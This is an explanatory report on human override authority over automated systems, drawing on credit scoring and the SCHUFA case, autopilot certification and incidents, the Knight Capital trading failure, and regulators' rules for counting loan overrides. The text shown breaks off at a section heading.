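# Human override authority that is kept but rarely used: lending, aviation, trading and AI agents

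## What override authority is and the forms it takes

Override authority is a person's power to reject, correct or stop what an automated system recommends or does. Loan officers hold it over credit scores, pilots over autopilots, traders over the algorithms that send their orders to market, and users over AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision). Lawmakers, regulators and customers often insist on it. Many people who hold it rarely use it, and an outsider can't tell from that alone whether the arrangement is working.

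*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, concerned a loan applicant identified only as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA, a German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness, gave it negative information about her. When OQ asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and broadly described its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions about contracts. By that account, the lender could have ignored the score and granted the loan. But according to the German court that referred the case, a bank that receives too low a score refuses the loan "in almost all cases".

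*Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), guidance on certifying autopilots from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes a pattern from service experience. When more ice builds up on one wing than on the other, the autopilot compensates by holding the controls over to one side. In the worst case it holds them at or near the limit of its authority, which in aviation means how far the system may move the controls. The crew may be unaware of this for a long time. If the autopilot then disconnects, it stops compensating and the aircraft rolls, which the FAA warns can lead to a loss of control. The pilots could have disconnected the autopilot and flown the aircraft themselves at any time before it disconnected.

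The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes a software failure on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of the eight servers in the firm's order router, and incoming orders triggered old, disused code on that server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the function that counted how many shares an order had already obtained, so the old code kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became more than 4 million trades. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the router stayed connected to the market while the technology team looked for the fault. Knight ultimately lost over $460 million.

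We can conclude little from the fact alone that nobody overruled the machine in time. OQ said some of the data about her were wrong, but a careful loan officer with the whole file might also have refused her. The pilots never considered whether to take over because they didn't know there was a decision to make. Knight's staff knew something had gone wrong, but they tried to repair the system when they could have disconnected it.

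### What counts as an override

An override is a person's decision that replaces, changes or stops what an automated system recommended or was doing. Specialists often use the word more narrowly. For the FAA, a pilot overrides an autopilot by opposing or altering what it is doing without first disengaging it, so pressing the disconnect button is not an override. In banking, an override is a lending decision that goes against the credit score. The broader definition covers all of these, including the disconnect button. It excludes checking the system's output and agreeing with it. It also excludes accidents, such as a pilot leaning on the control column without noticing, because the pilot has decided nothing.

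The definition also does not imply that more overrides are better. The OCC (1997), the regulator of US national banks, told bank managers to review how their overrides performed, and it listed "excessive overrides" among the improper uses of credit scoring that its examiners had found. It accepted that bankers would sometimes depart from the score, but objected when they did so often enough that they were using the score inconsistently.

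### Five forms, sorted by when the person acts

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) mentions three ways a supervisor can influence a system: intervening while it runs, reversing its faulty decisions and adjusting its parameters. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) names taking manual control, overwriting outputs, and stopping the system and calling in others, such as its developers. Overrides can be sorted by timing into five forms: approval before the action, correction during it, a stop command, reversal afterwards and limits set in advance. This sorting is useful because timing determines what happens when the person does nothing.

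When a person must approve an action in advance, the system can't proceed without them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, contains a strict example. An organisation that uses a remote biometric identification system, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. (The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.) Reviewers override the system by refusing to confirm a match. In principle this is the strongest of the five forms, since a match can't be acted on if the reviewers are absent, but it fails if they confirm everything.

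Correction takes place while the system is running. The FAA's typical example of override in the narrow sense is a pilot who receives a collision warning and may have to pull or push against the engaged autopilot at once. Its guidance also asks that pilots be able to overrule the autothrust, which sets engine power, by moving the thrust levers with one hand, and it allows designers to leave the autothrust engaged while they do so. If the pilot does nothing, the automatic setting stands, so correction depends on a person noticing the problem, whereas a system that needs approval has to wait for a person before it acts.

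A stop command ends the whole operation. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system can interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A safe state is hard to reach because stopping a system does not reverse what it has already done. Traders have a kill switch, which cancels a system's open orders and prevents it from sending more but does not undo trades. When Knight finally stopped the flow of orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and a bet of about $3.15 billion against other shares. Its loss came from those positions. Likewise, a pilot who disconnects the autopilot when there is ice on the wing has to fly the aircraft in that condition.

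When humans review a machine's decision only afterwards, it stays in force until somebody challenges it, and often the person affected has to start the challenge. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, people must be able to obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision when a company bases it solely on automated processing because this is necessary for a contract or they have explicitly consented. Later reversal suits lending better than aviation, because a bank can still lend to someone it wrongly turned down last month, although the applicant may no longer need the money.

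With limits set in advance, a person decides before any case comes up, and software applies the decision to every case that follows. The US market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to have controls that prevent orders beyond pre-set credit or capital thresholds. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the stray trades accumulated, but had not linked it to anything that would block an order. The limit therefore worked only if an employee remembered it, compared it with the screen and acted. One trading group elsewhere in the firm had strategies that shut down automatically once they passed a profit-and-loss limit.

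Whether a limit counts as an override is debatable. It fits the definition, since a person has decided what the system may not do, but it does not appear in a count of interventions. When bank managers choose a cut-off, the credit score below which the lender's system declines an applicant, they exercise a good deal of control and may then have little reason to intervene in individual applications.

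### The right to decide and actual influence

Holding one of these powers does not guarantee influence over the results. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. They argued that a superior who can always overrule a subordinate will still approve the subordinate's proposals if she knows too little to choose better. The same argument can apply when a credit score or an autopilot takes the subordinate's place.

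The CJEU drew a similar distinction under data-protection law. SCHUFA, a credit agency, argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that where a score plays a determining role in the granting of credit, calculating the score is itself a decision that significantly affects the applicant. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could avoid the restrictions on automated decisions by having one firm calculate the score and another grant the credit. The judgment also notes that a bank generally does not have information about how the agency calculated the score. The bank therefore has the formal authority to disagree with the score but no means of examining it.

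For the right to have effect, a person needs five things:

- Information: the person has to know what the system is doing, why that might be wrong, and what an intervention would change.
- Time: there has to be enough of it to understand the situation and act before the harm is done.
- Skill: the person has to be able to judge the case, and to do the job or choose the right remedy once the machine is out of the way.
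- Willingness: the person has to want to intervene, at the price of delay, extra work or blame if the machine turns out to have been right.
- A control that works: the button, lever or refusal has to exist and to have the effect that the person expects.

Sterz and colleagues give a stricter list that overlaps with this one. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The overseer must have *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects; *epistemic access*, sufficient knowledge of the situation; *self-control*, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through; and *fitting intentions*, which suit the role and above all include the intention to reduce risk. Time and skill are not among the four because Sterz and colleagues treat them as causes of these conditions. Time pressure can reduce an overseer's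 knowledge, and even their causal power if, for instance, they have only a split second to overwrite an output. A competent person is more likely to meet the conditions and keep meeting them. For anyone inspecting a workplace, it is easier to treat time and skill separately, because an employer can change them directly.

Self-control covers lapses of attention, a problem that the list of five does not name. A person who supervises a fleet of driverless vehicles on an uneventful shift may be willing to intervene and still find that their mind has wandered. In practice, the lapse shows up as missing information. The four conditions are a philosophical definition, so the "if and only if" is not based on experiments. On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so a reviewer who has no real chance of understanding or changing the outcome is not morally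 responsible for it, even if they signed the form.

Several conditions failed together at Knight. From about 8 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails naming the router and an error in the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The main risk monitor did not display the limits for each account, and it lagged when volumes were high. The troubled account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from. Staff therefore had poor information despite having plenty of data. When they tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers on which it was working correctly, which set off the old code on those servers too. The firm had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no guidance on when to disconnect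 it. Nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that staff were unwilling to intervene.

Aviation regulators have to make assumptions about how quickly pilots will respond. The US certification rule for flight guidance systems, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), forbids hazardous deviations from the flight path even after a malfunction, assuming that the pilot begins to correct "within a reasonable period of time". The rule therefore places demands on the pilot as well as the equipment. For iced wings, the FAA calls for a warning early enough for the crew to take over with their hands already on the controls. It also asks designers to set the warning threshold carefully, because crews come to regard a warning that sounds too often as a nuisance.

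A control can also respond in a way that defeats its user. According to EASA's *NPA No 18-2006* (2006), the crew and the autopilot took conflicting actions in the 1994 accident at Nagoya, Japan. The aircraft ended up badly out of trim, with high thrust and its nose too high for the airflow, and it stalled and crashed. Perhaps with such cases in mind, the pilots' association ALPA Japan asks in its position paper *Crew awareness of and authority over systems affecting flight path and energy* for "full and sole authority and capability" to choose the level of automation. Capability matters as well as authority, since the Nagoya pilots did intervene and still crashed. Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to have an effect, such as a broken stop button, a *pseudo-option*. They distinguish it from an option that is real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for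 no good reason.

That separation is harder to make from the outside, because a button that doesn't work and a button that nobody dares to press leave the same record. This makes willingness the least visible of the five conditions. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that people who must file a report after each override may leave a doubtful output alone if they don't expect to have a good explanation for overriding it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on workshops and research into job design, adopts the same four conditions and proposes that more satisfying work would make the right intentions more likely.

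A firm can have its documents in order and still lack all this. In March 2012, less than five months before the loss, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate that Rule 15c3-5 requires. Because of a drafting error he did not notice, it stated only that the firm had "processes" in place to comply. The SEC replied that certifying that processes exist is not the same as certifying that the controls are reasonably designed. The firm's assessment had consisted largely of listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Article 14 of the AI Act has a related gap, because it requires that people be *enabled* to override and stop the system, among other things, but includes no measure of whether they ever do so or do so well.

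Lenders, airlines, trading firms and users of AI agents therefore face two questions. When does the human control that buyers and regulators of these systems demand exist formally but not in practice? And how would one find out?

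## How loan officers override credit scores, and how often

From 1997 until April 2026 the OCC told US national banks how to count their overrides, so how often people use this power is clearer in lending than in most fields. In US mortgage lending, the power belongs to underwriters rather than to loan officers, the employees who deal with applicants. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) explains that loan officers suggest a type of loan, help borrowers with the form and make sure they supply the right documents, and a separate underwriting department then decides. For other loans, each bank chooses who may override a score and in what circumstances.

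A loan officer can affect the outcome without overriding the score. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the bulletin that contained the counting rules, warned about bankers who describe an applicant's credit information subjectively before entering it for scoring, or who help one applicant but not another to improve their qualifications. Either practice changes the score, so the final decision agrees with it and no override appears in the bank's figures.

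### One application, from score to tracking report

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a personal loan. The bank's scorecard awards points for facts that have predicted repayment in the past, such as her income and how long she has held her job and lived at her address. Software adds up the points.

To turn the total into a decision, managers choose a cut-off score. *Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 manual chapter for examiners of credit-card lenders from the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, describes managers weighing the revenue from approving more people against the cost of the additional bad loans. In an illustrative chart in the OCC's bulletin, a score of 200 corresponds to 60 good accounts for every bad one, so a bank with a cut-off of 200 accepts those odds for the weakest applicants it approves. If the market changes and the odds at 200 fall to 30 to one, as in the OCC's example,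 managers can raise the cut-off.

Suppose a bank's cut-off score is 200 and an applicant scores 192. The system recommends declining her, and at many banks no one would review that recommendation. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process*, another chapter of the same manual, describes score ranges in which the software approves or declines applicants automatically. This bank refers some cases to an underwriter, who sees that she keeps large deposits there, which the scorecard doesn't count, and approves the loan. His approval is a low-side override. If she had scored 215 and he had declined her because of a new court judgment against her, it would have been a high-side override. The FDIC notes that high-side overrides generally happen when damaging information is discovered.

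The underwriter then records a reason. The OCC sorted overrides into three types, and the FDIC's manual uses nearly the same ones:

- A policy override follows a special rule that management has set for certain kinds of application. A bank might, for example, decline anyone with a recent bankruptcy whatever their score.
- An informational override rests on facts that the scorecard doesn't contain, or that are available only in small quantities. The large deposits are the OCC's own example, along with sufficient collateral.
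- An intuitive override rests on what the OCC called "gut feeling".

The reason code matters when judging how much influence people have. An underwriter applying a bankruptcy rule has no more discretion than the software. Managers used their judgement when they wrote the rule, so it is a limit set in advance, even though the bank reports each case as an override. A bank could therefore report many policy overrides even if its underwriters never disagree with the score on their own initiative.

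Someone senior may also have to approve the decision. *Input and Output Overrides*, from the UAE's central bank (CBUAE), requires staff to document and justify every override of a model and to get approval at the appropriate level. If the override comes from the staff who sell the loans, the risk-management department must review it before it takes effect. Bahrain's central bank (CBB) also requires banks to identify who approves overrides of model-based ratings and to track how those overrides perform.

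Finally, the case goes into a tracking report. The OCC wanted a special report on all overrides, sorted by reason, so that managers could see whether staff were following policy and whether the loans were being repaid. The FDIC's manual describes a similar practice for loans approved as exceptions to policy. Banks mark these loans with a code so that they can compare them with ordinary ones, and often keep the code even after the condition that prompted it is gone. The OCC estimates that it can take 18 to 24 months for the quality of newly accepted borrowers to become apparent. When an underwriter declines someone with a good score, the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid a loan.

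Mortgage lending works similarly, but the recommendation comes from outside the lender. Most US mortgage applications that Bhutta and colleagues considered went through one of three automated underwriting systems: Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor, or the Federal Housing Administration's (FHA's) TOTAL scorecard. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders, and the FHA insures mortgages, mostly for people with small down payments or lower credit scores. The systems estimate the risk of default and check whether the loan is eligible to be bought or insured. Fannie Mae publishes the factors that Desktop Underwriter considers but not its algorithm, so underwriters can't recalculate its result.

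The lender does not have to follow the recommendation. Its underwriter may turn down a recommended loan because the borrower's income could not be verified or the appraiser valued the house at less than expected. The underwriter may also approve a loan without a favourable recommendation if, for example, the applicant has a good explanation for a blemish in her credit history.

### Counting overrides

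Vendors of scorecards generally agreed on what high-side and low-side overrides were, according to the OCC, but not on how to turn them into rates. For judging whether a scorecard was reliable, the OCC recommended these definitions:

High-side override rate = applicants above the cut-off whom the bank declined ÷ all applicants above the cut-off

Low-side override rate = applicants below the cut-off whom the bank approved ÷ all applicants below the cut-off

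Take a bank with 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 score above the cut-off and 400 below it. Underwriters decline 30 of the 600 and approve 12 of the 400. The bank therefore approves 582 people in all, 570 with the score's support and 12 against it. The same 42 overrides produce several different percentages:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High-side rate | 30 ÷ 600 | 5% |
| Low-side rate | 12 ÷ 400 | 3% |
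| Overall rate, as the FDIC defines it | 42 ÷ 1,000 | 4.2% |
| Low-side overrides as a share of approvals | 12 ÷ 582 | 2.1% |

Managers need the 2.1%, the share of new lending that goes against the score, to predict losses. The 3% is the chance that an applicant with a failing score gets a loan anyway. An "override rate" quoted without its denominator is close to useless.

Even 3% may understate how often underwriters use their power, because it can include applicants whose cases they never saw. Suppose the software automatically declined 340 of the 400 low scorers and sent only 60 to an underwriter, who approved 12. He overrode the score in 20% of the cases he saw.

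Banks can also lower their override rate by changing what counts as an override. Some replace the single cut-off score with a band, such as 190 to 210 in the OCC's example, and have an analyst review everyone in it. Many of these banks counted an override only when they approved someone below the band or declined someone above it. The OCC called this inappropriate and told banks to treat the band's upper score as the cut-off when they analysed overrides.

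The difference can be large. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 550 score above 210, 100 fall in the band and 350 score below 190. Analysts approve 7 of the 350 and 40 of the 100. If the bank leaves out the band, its low-side rate is 7 out of 350, or 2%. By the OCC's method, which includes the band, it is 47 out of 450, or 10.4%.

The banks had a point, because the system makes no recommendation for applicants in the band. An analyst who approves one isn't reversing anything, so strictly speaking there is no override. But the OCC wanted to know how well the scorecard assessed marginal applicants, who fall within the band. A bank that left the band out would have had no measure of its analysts' judgement in the cases where it had asked for it.

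### Why supervisors wanted few overrides

In its bulletin, the OCC told banks to set a policy on maximum override rates and to monitor the levels closely, but it gave no number. Rules of thumb of 10% and 5% circulated in the industry around 1999, but they are trade hearsay with no support in the bulletin. The OCC accepted that a reasonable rate would depend on the product, on whether the bank relied on the score alone or used it as one tool among several, and on how far the bank had moved from human to automated underwriting. Rates might rise temporarily while staff learned to trust a new system. The OCC told banks to phase out overrides that they could not show to be effective.

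In its manual, the FDIC warns more bluntly that a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score". If underwriters keep approving applicants who score below the cut-off, the bank no longer knows how much risk it has taken on and cannot easily tell whether its losses come from the scorecard or the underwriters. Where approval is automated, the FDIC expects exceptions to lending policy to be rare.

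Yet the same manual lists extremely low or non-existent exception volumes among the warning signs that might need follow-up. The FDIC's concern is that a bank with no exceptions may have a policy too general to rule anything out. The manual doesn't mention another possible explanation, that the underwriters have stopped looking.

Each override also creates a legal risk under fair-lending law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The OCC reasoned that if a bank decides on scores alone, two applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so treating them differently is not unequal treatment. That defence no longer covers every case once the bank permits overrides, so the OCC told its examiners to focus on overrides. An examiner might take an applicant approved through a low-side override and look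 for people from a protected group who scored about as well and were refused. The examiner might also compare members of a protected group whom the bank declined despite good scores with others who had similar scores and got their loans.

A bank can respond by training its underwriters and writing clear rules about who may override a score and why, as the OCC asked. It can also allow fewer overrides, which is cheaper. Underwriters have much less to explain when they follow the score.

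Supervisors later put more weight on a different reading, in which frequent overrides are a sign that the model is faulty. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve, jointly with the OCC, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter known as SR 11-7. The attachment, which the OCC published as OCC (2011), states that people will at times ignore, alter or reverse the output of virtually any model. It treats such overrides as evidence that the model has limitations or is not performing as intended. A high rate of overrides, or an override process that consistently improves results, is often a sign that the model needs revision.

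When a bank uses overrides to improve its scorecard, a falling override rate can be a good sign. If underwriters keep approving rejected applicants who have large deposits, and those applicants repay, the bank can add deposits to the scorecard. Underwriters then have less to correct. But the rate also falls when underwriters learn that overrides get them into trouble, so the rate alone doesn't show which has happened.

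The UAE's central bank has a similar but stricter rule. Banks must limit the frequency and size of overrides. If they override a model's inputs or outputs often and materially, the model counts as unfit for purpose and they must recalibrate or replace it. They also may not ignore an approved model because its results are commercially disappointing. That prohibition seems reasonable, since the people who want to override a refusal sometimes earn money from the loan.

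### The change of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 US regulators withdrew much of this guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 1997 bulletin, including the appendix with the override formulas, and the OCC's version of the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued joint guidance the same day. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, contains that guidance and replaced SR 11-7.

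SR 26-2 does not mention overrides. It uses the word "overlay" only for an adjustment that a bank makes to a model or its output. Banks should still compare a model's predictions with what happened and have independent experts challenge the model, so a bank could still study its overrides as part of that work. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for not following it, although regulators can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices resulting from poor model management. Regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

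The practical effect is hard to predict. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still applies, so a bank that treats applicants unequally when it overrides scores can be breaking the law, and many banks will presumably keep producing their current reports. But national banks no longer have an OCC formula to follow, or OCC guidance against leaving out the cut-off band. If banks start to count overrides differently, outsiders will find it harder to compare their rates.

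### How often lenders depart from the recommendation

Despite the guidance on calculating override rates, neither the OCC's documents nor the FDIC's manual gives an industry-wide rate for credit cards, car loans or small-business loans. The mortgage data are better, but the best figures cover 2018 and 2019, and none of these sources gives a current industry-wide rate.

Override rates can be difficult to work out from outside a lender. In *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review*, presented at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in 2001, Collins, Harvey and Nigro analysed 2,266 applications for unsecured home-improvement loans that one large regional lender received in 1996. The lender used its own custom score alongside a general credit bureau score and declined 41.7% of applicants. Collins and colleagues report no override rate. To see what the custom score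 would have done by itself, they picked a cut-off, 191, that would have declined the same percentage.

They also looked at the 444 applicants who scored between 195 and 210, just above that line. The lender declined about 23% of them. This may not be the true high-side override rate for marginal applicants, because the researchers reconstructed the 191 cut-off and the lender's real one may have been different. Some of these people may also have been refused because of a poor credit-bureau score.

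In the study, the custom score alone did not decide who was denied. Applied strictly, it would have produced a gap of more than 30 percentage points between the denial rates of lower-income and higher-income applicants, but the actual gap was about 23 points. The underwriters, the second score, or both helped lower-income applicants relative to the custom score.

Bhutta and colleagues had far more data, with 8,975,213 mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. They used the confidential version of the records that US lenders report to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Since 2018, most lenders have had to include the automated system's recommendation in these records. The study included only applications for standard 30-year fixed-rate loans that had gone through one of the three main systems, and left out those that borrowers had withdrawn or never completed.

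Lenders denied 10% of the applications, while the automated systems did not recommend approving 6%. In 9% of cases, a person or a lender's own rule overrode the system's recommendation.

Lenders and the systems disagreed on 9% of applications, and lenders denied 4 percentage points more of all applications than the systems did. The two kinds of disagreement therefore add up to 9% and differ by 4 points. Lenders declined an applicant the system had recommended in about 6.5% of all applications, and approved one it had not recommended in about 2.5%. More than two-thirds of the disagreements went against the applicant.

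In the OCC's figures, 94% of applications had a favourable recommendation, and lenders declined about 7% of those. They approved roughly 40% of the remaining 6%. Because the published percentages are rounded, the 40% figure could be anywhere from about 32% to 50%, but even at 32%, refusals were far less automatic than those the German court described in the SCHUFA case. Approvals without a favourable recommendation made up less than 3% of all approved loans.

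The 40% may overstate how often lenders disagreed with the system about risk. Bhutta and colleagues counted an application as an automated denial unless the system found both that the risk was acceptable and that the loan was eligible for the programme, so lenders may have approved some loans that had failed only on eligibility. The sample also leaves out anyone who withdrew after a poor result. If lenders discouraged many such people, the true chance of getting a loan after an unfavourable recommendation was lower.

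Nor does every disagreement mean that an underwriter thought the system had judged badly. Bhutta and colleagues express the two decisions as equations:

System's decision = *g*(*X*, *u*)

Lender's decision = *h*(*X\**, *u*, *w*, *r*) + *e*

*X* stands for the risk factors in the data, such as the credit score, the applicant's debt payments relative to income and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. *u* stands for factors that the system uses but the researchers can't see, such as cash reserves. The lender may have corrected data (*X\**), because a payslip or an appraisal has changed the numbers since the system ran. It may have additional information (*w*), illegally take race into account (*r*) or make a mistake (*e*). Its rule *h* may also be stricter than the system's rule *g*.

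When an underwriter declines a loan because the appraisal came in low, he is correcting the information the system used, and the system might well have declined the loan too if it had been given the appraisal. So 9% probably overstates how often underwriters disagreed with the system's judgement on the same information. It is still a fair measure of how often the final decision differed from the system's first answer.

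### Overlays

Lenders often add their own requirements, called overlays, to those of the automated system. Suppose the system recommends a borrower with a credit score of 610 because the rest of her file is strong, but the lender refuses anyone below 640. The underwriter who turns her down departs from the system's recommendation because his employer's rule requires it.

Lenders may be stricter than the government-backed body that will bear most of the credit risk, partly because they worry about having to take back a bad loan or face a lawsuit over it, even if the loan is nominally guaranteed.

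An overlay, like a cut-off, is a limit that managers set in advance. An override rate calculated from outcomes, like the one from the mortgage data, reflects both these limits and the underwriters' own decisions, so it doesn't measure how much discretion individual underwriters have.

Bhutta and colleagues asked whether lenders override automated systems in a racially biased way. Neither the systems nor the lenders are allowed to consider race or stand-ins for it such as neighbourhood, but lenders' reasons are harder to inspect. Lenders and systems disagreed on 15% of applications from Black borrowers and 8% of those from White borrowers.

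The raw denial rates were 18% for Black applicants and 8% for White applicants. In a regression without other controls, the gap was 9.1 percentage points. It fell to 4.3 points when the researchers controlled for the automated recommendations, and to 2 points when they added credit score, debt, income, loan size, location and lender. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, about 1 point remained. The remaining gap reflects overrides in both directions. Lenders were more likely to decline a minority applicant the system had recommended, and more likely to approve a White applicant it had not recommended.

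That looks like the pattern OCC examiners were meant to search for. To test whether it came from bias or from overlays, Bhutta and colleagues measured how strict each large lender was by how readily it turned down White applicants with given characteristics. If the gap came from tough standards on factors missing from the data, such as savings, it should be wider at strict lenders. For Black applicants, the unexplained gap was 3.8 points at the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points at the most lenient third. Loans from stricter lenders also performed better than their visible characteristics would predict, which fits the idea that those lenders were screening for real differences in risk.

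The researchers concluded that unequal treatment explains less than the remaining 1 to 2 points, and the version in the *Journal of Finance* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) keeps that conclusion. It is persuasive, but the test is indirect and does not rule out bias in individual overrides. An overlay can also shut out more minority applicants even when every underwriter applies it evenly, and the rules on individual overrides don't address that problem. Bhutta and colleagues doubt that such strict overlays are entirely justified when the government takes most of the credit risk.

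## How pilots take over from the autopilot, and how often

Airline pilots use several automated systems at once. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, the autothrottle sets engine power, and the flight management system calculates the flight path from the route, altitudes and speeds the crew enters. Pilots adjust these systems on most flights, usually because a controller has asked for something different or the weather has changed. They much less often overrule a system because it is doing the wrong thing, and the best-known statistics on pilots' interventions don't count these cases separately.

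### From turning a knob to flying by hand

The mildest intervention is to change the autopilot's target. In NPR's *Air Safety On Autopilot?*, flight instructor Tom Peterson turns a simulated regional jet by rotating a knob to a new heading and pressing a button to confirm it. The autopilot stays on and flies the turn. This is an override in the broad sense because he changes what the system is doing, but he isn't correcting an error.

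A pilot can also change the autopilot's mode, the rule it follows to reach its target. In a basic mode such as vertical speed, the autopilot holds the rate of climb or descent the pilot has picked, while in more advanced modes the flight management system calculates the descent. PARC/CAST (2013), a working group of US regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots' representatives, found that crews regularly had to return to basic modes, often with the speed brakes out, because the advanced modes could not easily accommodate air traffic controllers' instructions. The pilots then had to do the monitoring and recalculation themselves.

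The autopilot system sometimes switches modes by itself, for instance when the aircraft cannot hold the planned path at the chosen speed, and the crew may not notice. Crews can also select the wrong mode, and PARC/CAST counted such errors in 27% of the accidents it reviewed. In one of them, in 2004, the crew of a Pinnacle Airlines jet set the autopilot to climb in vertical speed mode, and it followed that setting to 41,000 feet, where the aircraft had critically little energy left.

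The next step is to disconnect the autopilot. Pat Veillette, a business-jet pilot interviewed by NPR, was descending towards Salt Lake City in busy airspace when his aircraft abruptly pitched up. He and the other pilot had set the automation to continue the descent, and both reached for the controls. Veillette recovered without going dangerously off course, but he never found out why the aircraft pitched up. He didn't need to know the cause to take over, because he could see that the aircraft wasn't following the planned descent.

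Disconnecting the autopilot does not always switch off the autothrottle, so a pilot who wants to fly entirely by hand has to take over the thrust levers too. In 2009 the autothrottle of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam received a wrong altitude from one instrument and reduced the engines to idle. The aircraft slowed until it stalled. Either pilot could have pushed the levers forward, but neither noticed the falling speed in time.

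If every change of target or mode counts as an override, pilots override the automation on nearly every flight. PARC/CAST reported that crews complete only one flight in ten as originally planned and entered into the flight management system. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, which found that only 12.4% kept fully to the path and altitudes of the published arrival route. Many of these deviations may be sensible responses to storms or traffic, but Holbrook and colleagues caution that the reasons are unknown. These figures measure how often plans change, not how often pilots think the automation is wrong.

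### Limits that the pilot may or may not push past

On a modern fly-by-wire airliner, some automation remains even after the pilot has disconnected both the autopilot and the autothrottle. The pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. This lets designers build in flight-envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely.

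Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft, starting with the A320, have hard flight limits. If the pilot pulls the sidestick all the way back, the computers deliver only as much as the limits allow. These limits no longer apply after certain failures, when the computers revert to simpler rules. Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft limits, which pilots can exceed if they use enough force on the controls, which get heavier as the aircraft approaches the limits.

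The argument for hard limits is that a pilot in an emergency can demand the maximum at once without having to judge where the danger begins. When a US Airways A320 lost thrust after hitting birds and came down on the Hudson River in 2009, US investigators concluded that the protection against too high an angle of attack had played a positive role. (The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls.)

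The argument for soft limits is that the computers may be wrong. In 2008, false angle-of-attack data led the computers on Qantas flight 72, an A330, to push the nose down twice in cruise. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a report sponsored by the FAA, include this flight among 14 accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. Engineers set a hard limit in advance, and the pilot has no formal authority to override it in flight. Two accidents can't settle which design is safer, since each shows a situation that its design handles well or badly.

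### How much of a flight pilots fly by hand

The time pilots spend flying by hand is easier to measure, because flight recorders log whether the autopilot is on. Barry (2018), in *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?*, analyzed a year of data from one fleet of Airbus A319s, about 14,000 mostly short flights that averaged just under 72 minutes in the air. In 95% of them, the autopilot was off for less than seven minutes and 20 seconds, which is about 10% of the average flight time. In nearly 80%, pilots flew by hand for only about four minutes, or less than 6% of the average flight time.

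The FAA similarly estimates that pilots use automation 90% of the time in flight, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, an audit that the US Congress requested. The auditors also found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand, so its estimate deserves less weight than recorded data. Barry's data, however, come from a single short-haul fleet. The share flown by hand is probably smaller still on long-haul flights, which have a much longer cruise.

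Neither figure measures how often pilots override the autopilot. Pilots normally take off by hand, and they usually land by hand when they can see the runway well enough, so disconnecting the autopilot shortly before a routine landing is part of the usual plan. A crew can also change headings and modes a dozen times without adding to the hand-flying total.

Barry's data must include some unplanned takeovers, most likely among the few flights with unusually long periods of manual flying. But those flights also include training flights, flights on which the autopilot was off for technical reasons and, Barry suggests, some on which pilots wanted to practise. Identifying the unplanned takeovers would require knowing why each crew switched the autopilot off, which the recorder doesn't log. Hand-flying time is a better measure of how much practice pilots get, and so of whether they keep the skill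 to take over, than of how often they disagree with the system.

### One flight in five, and the 157,000 claim

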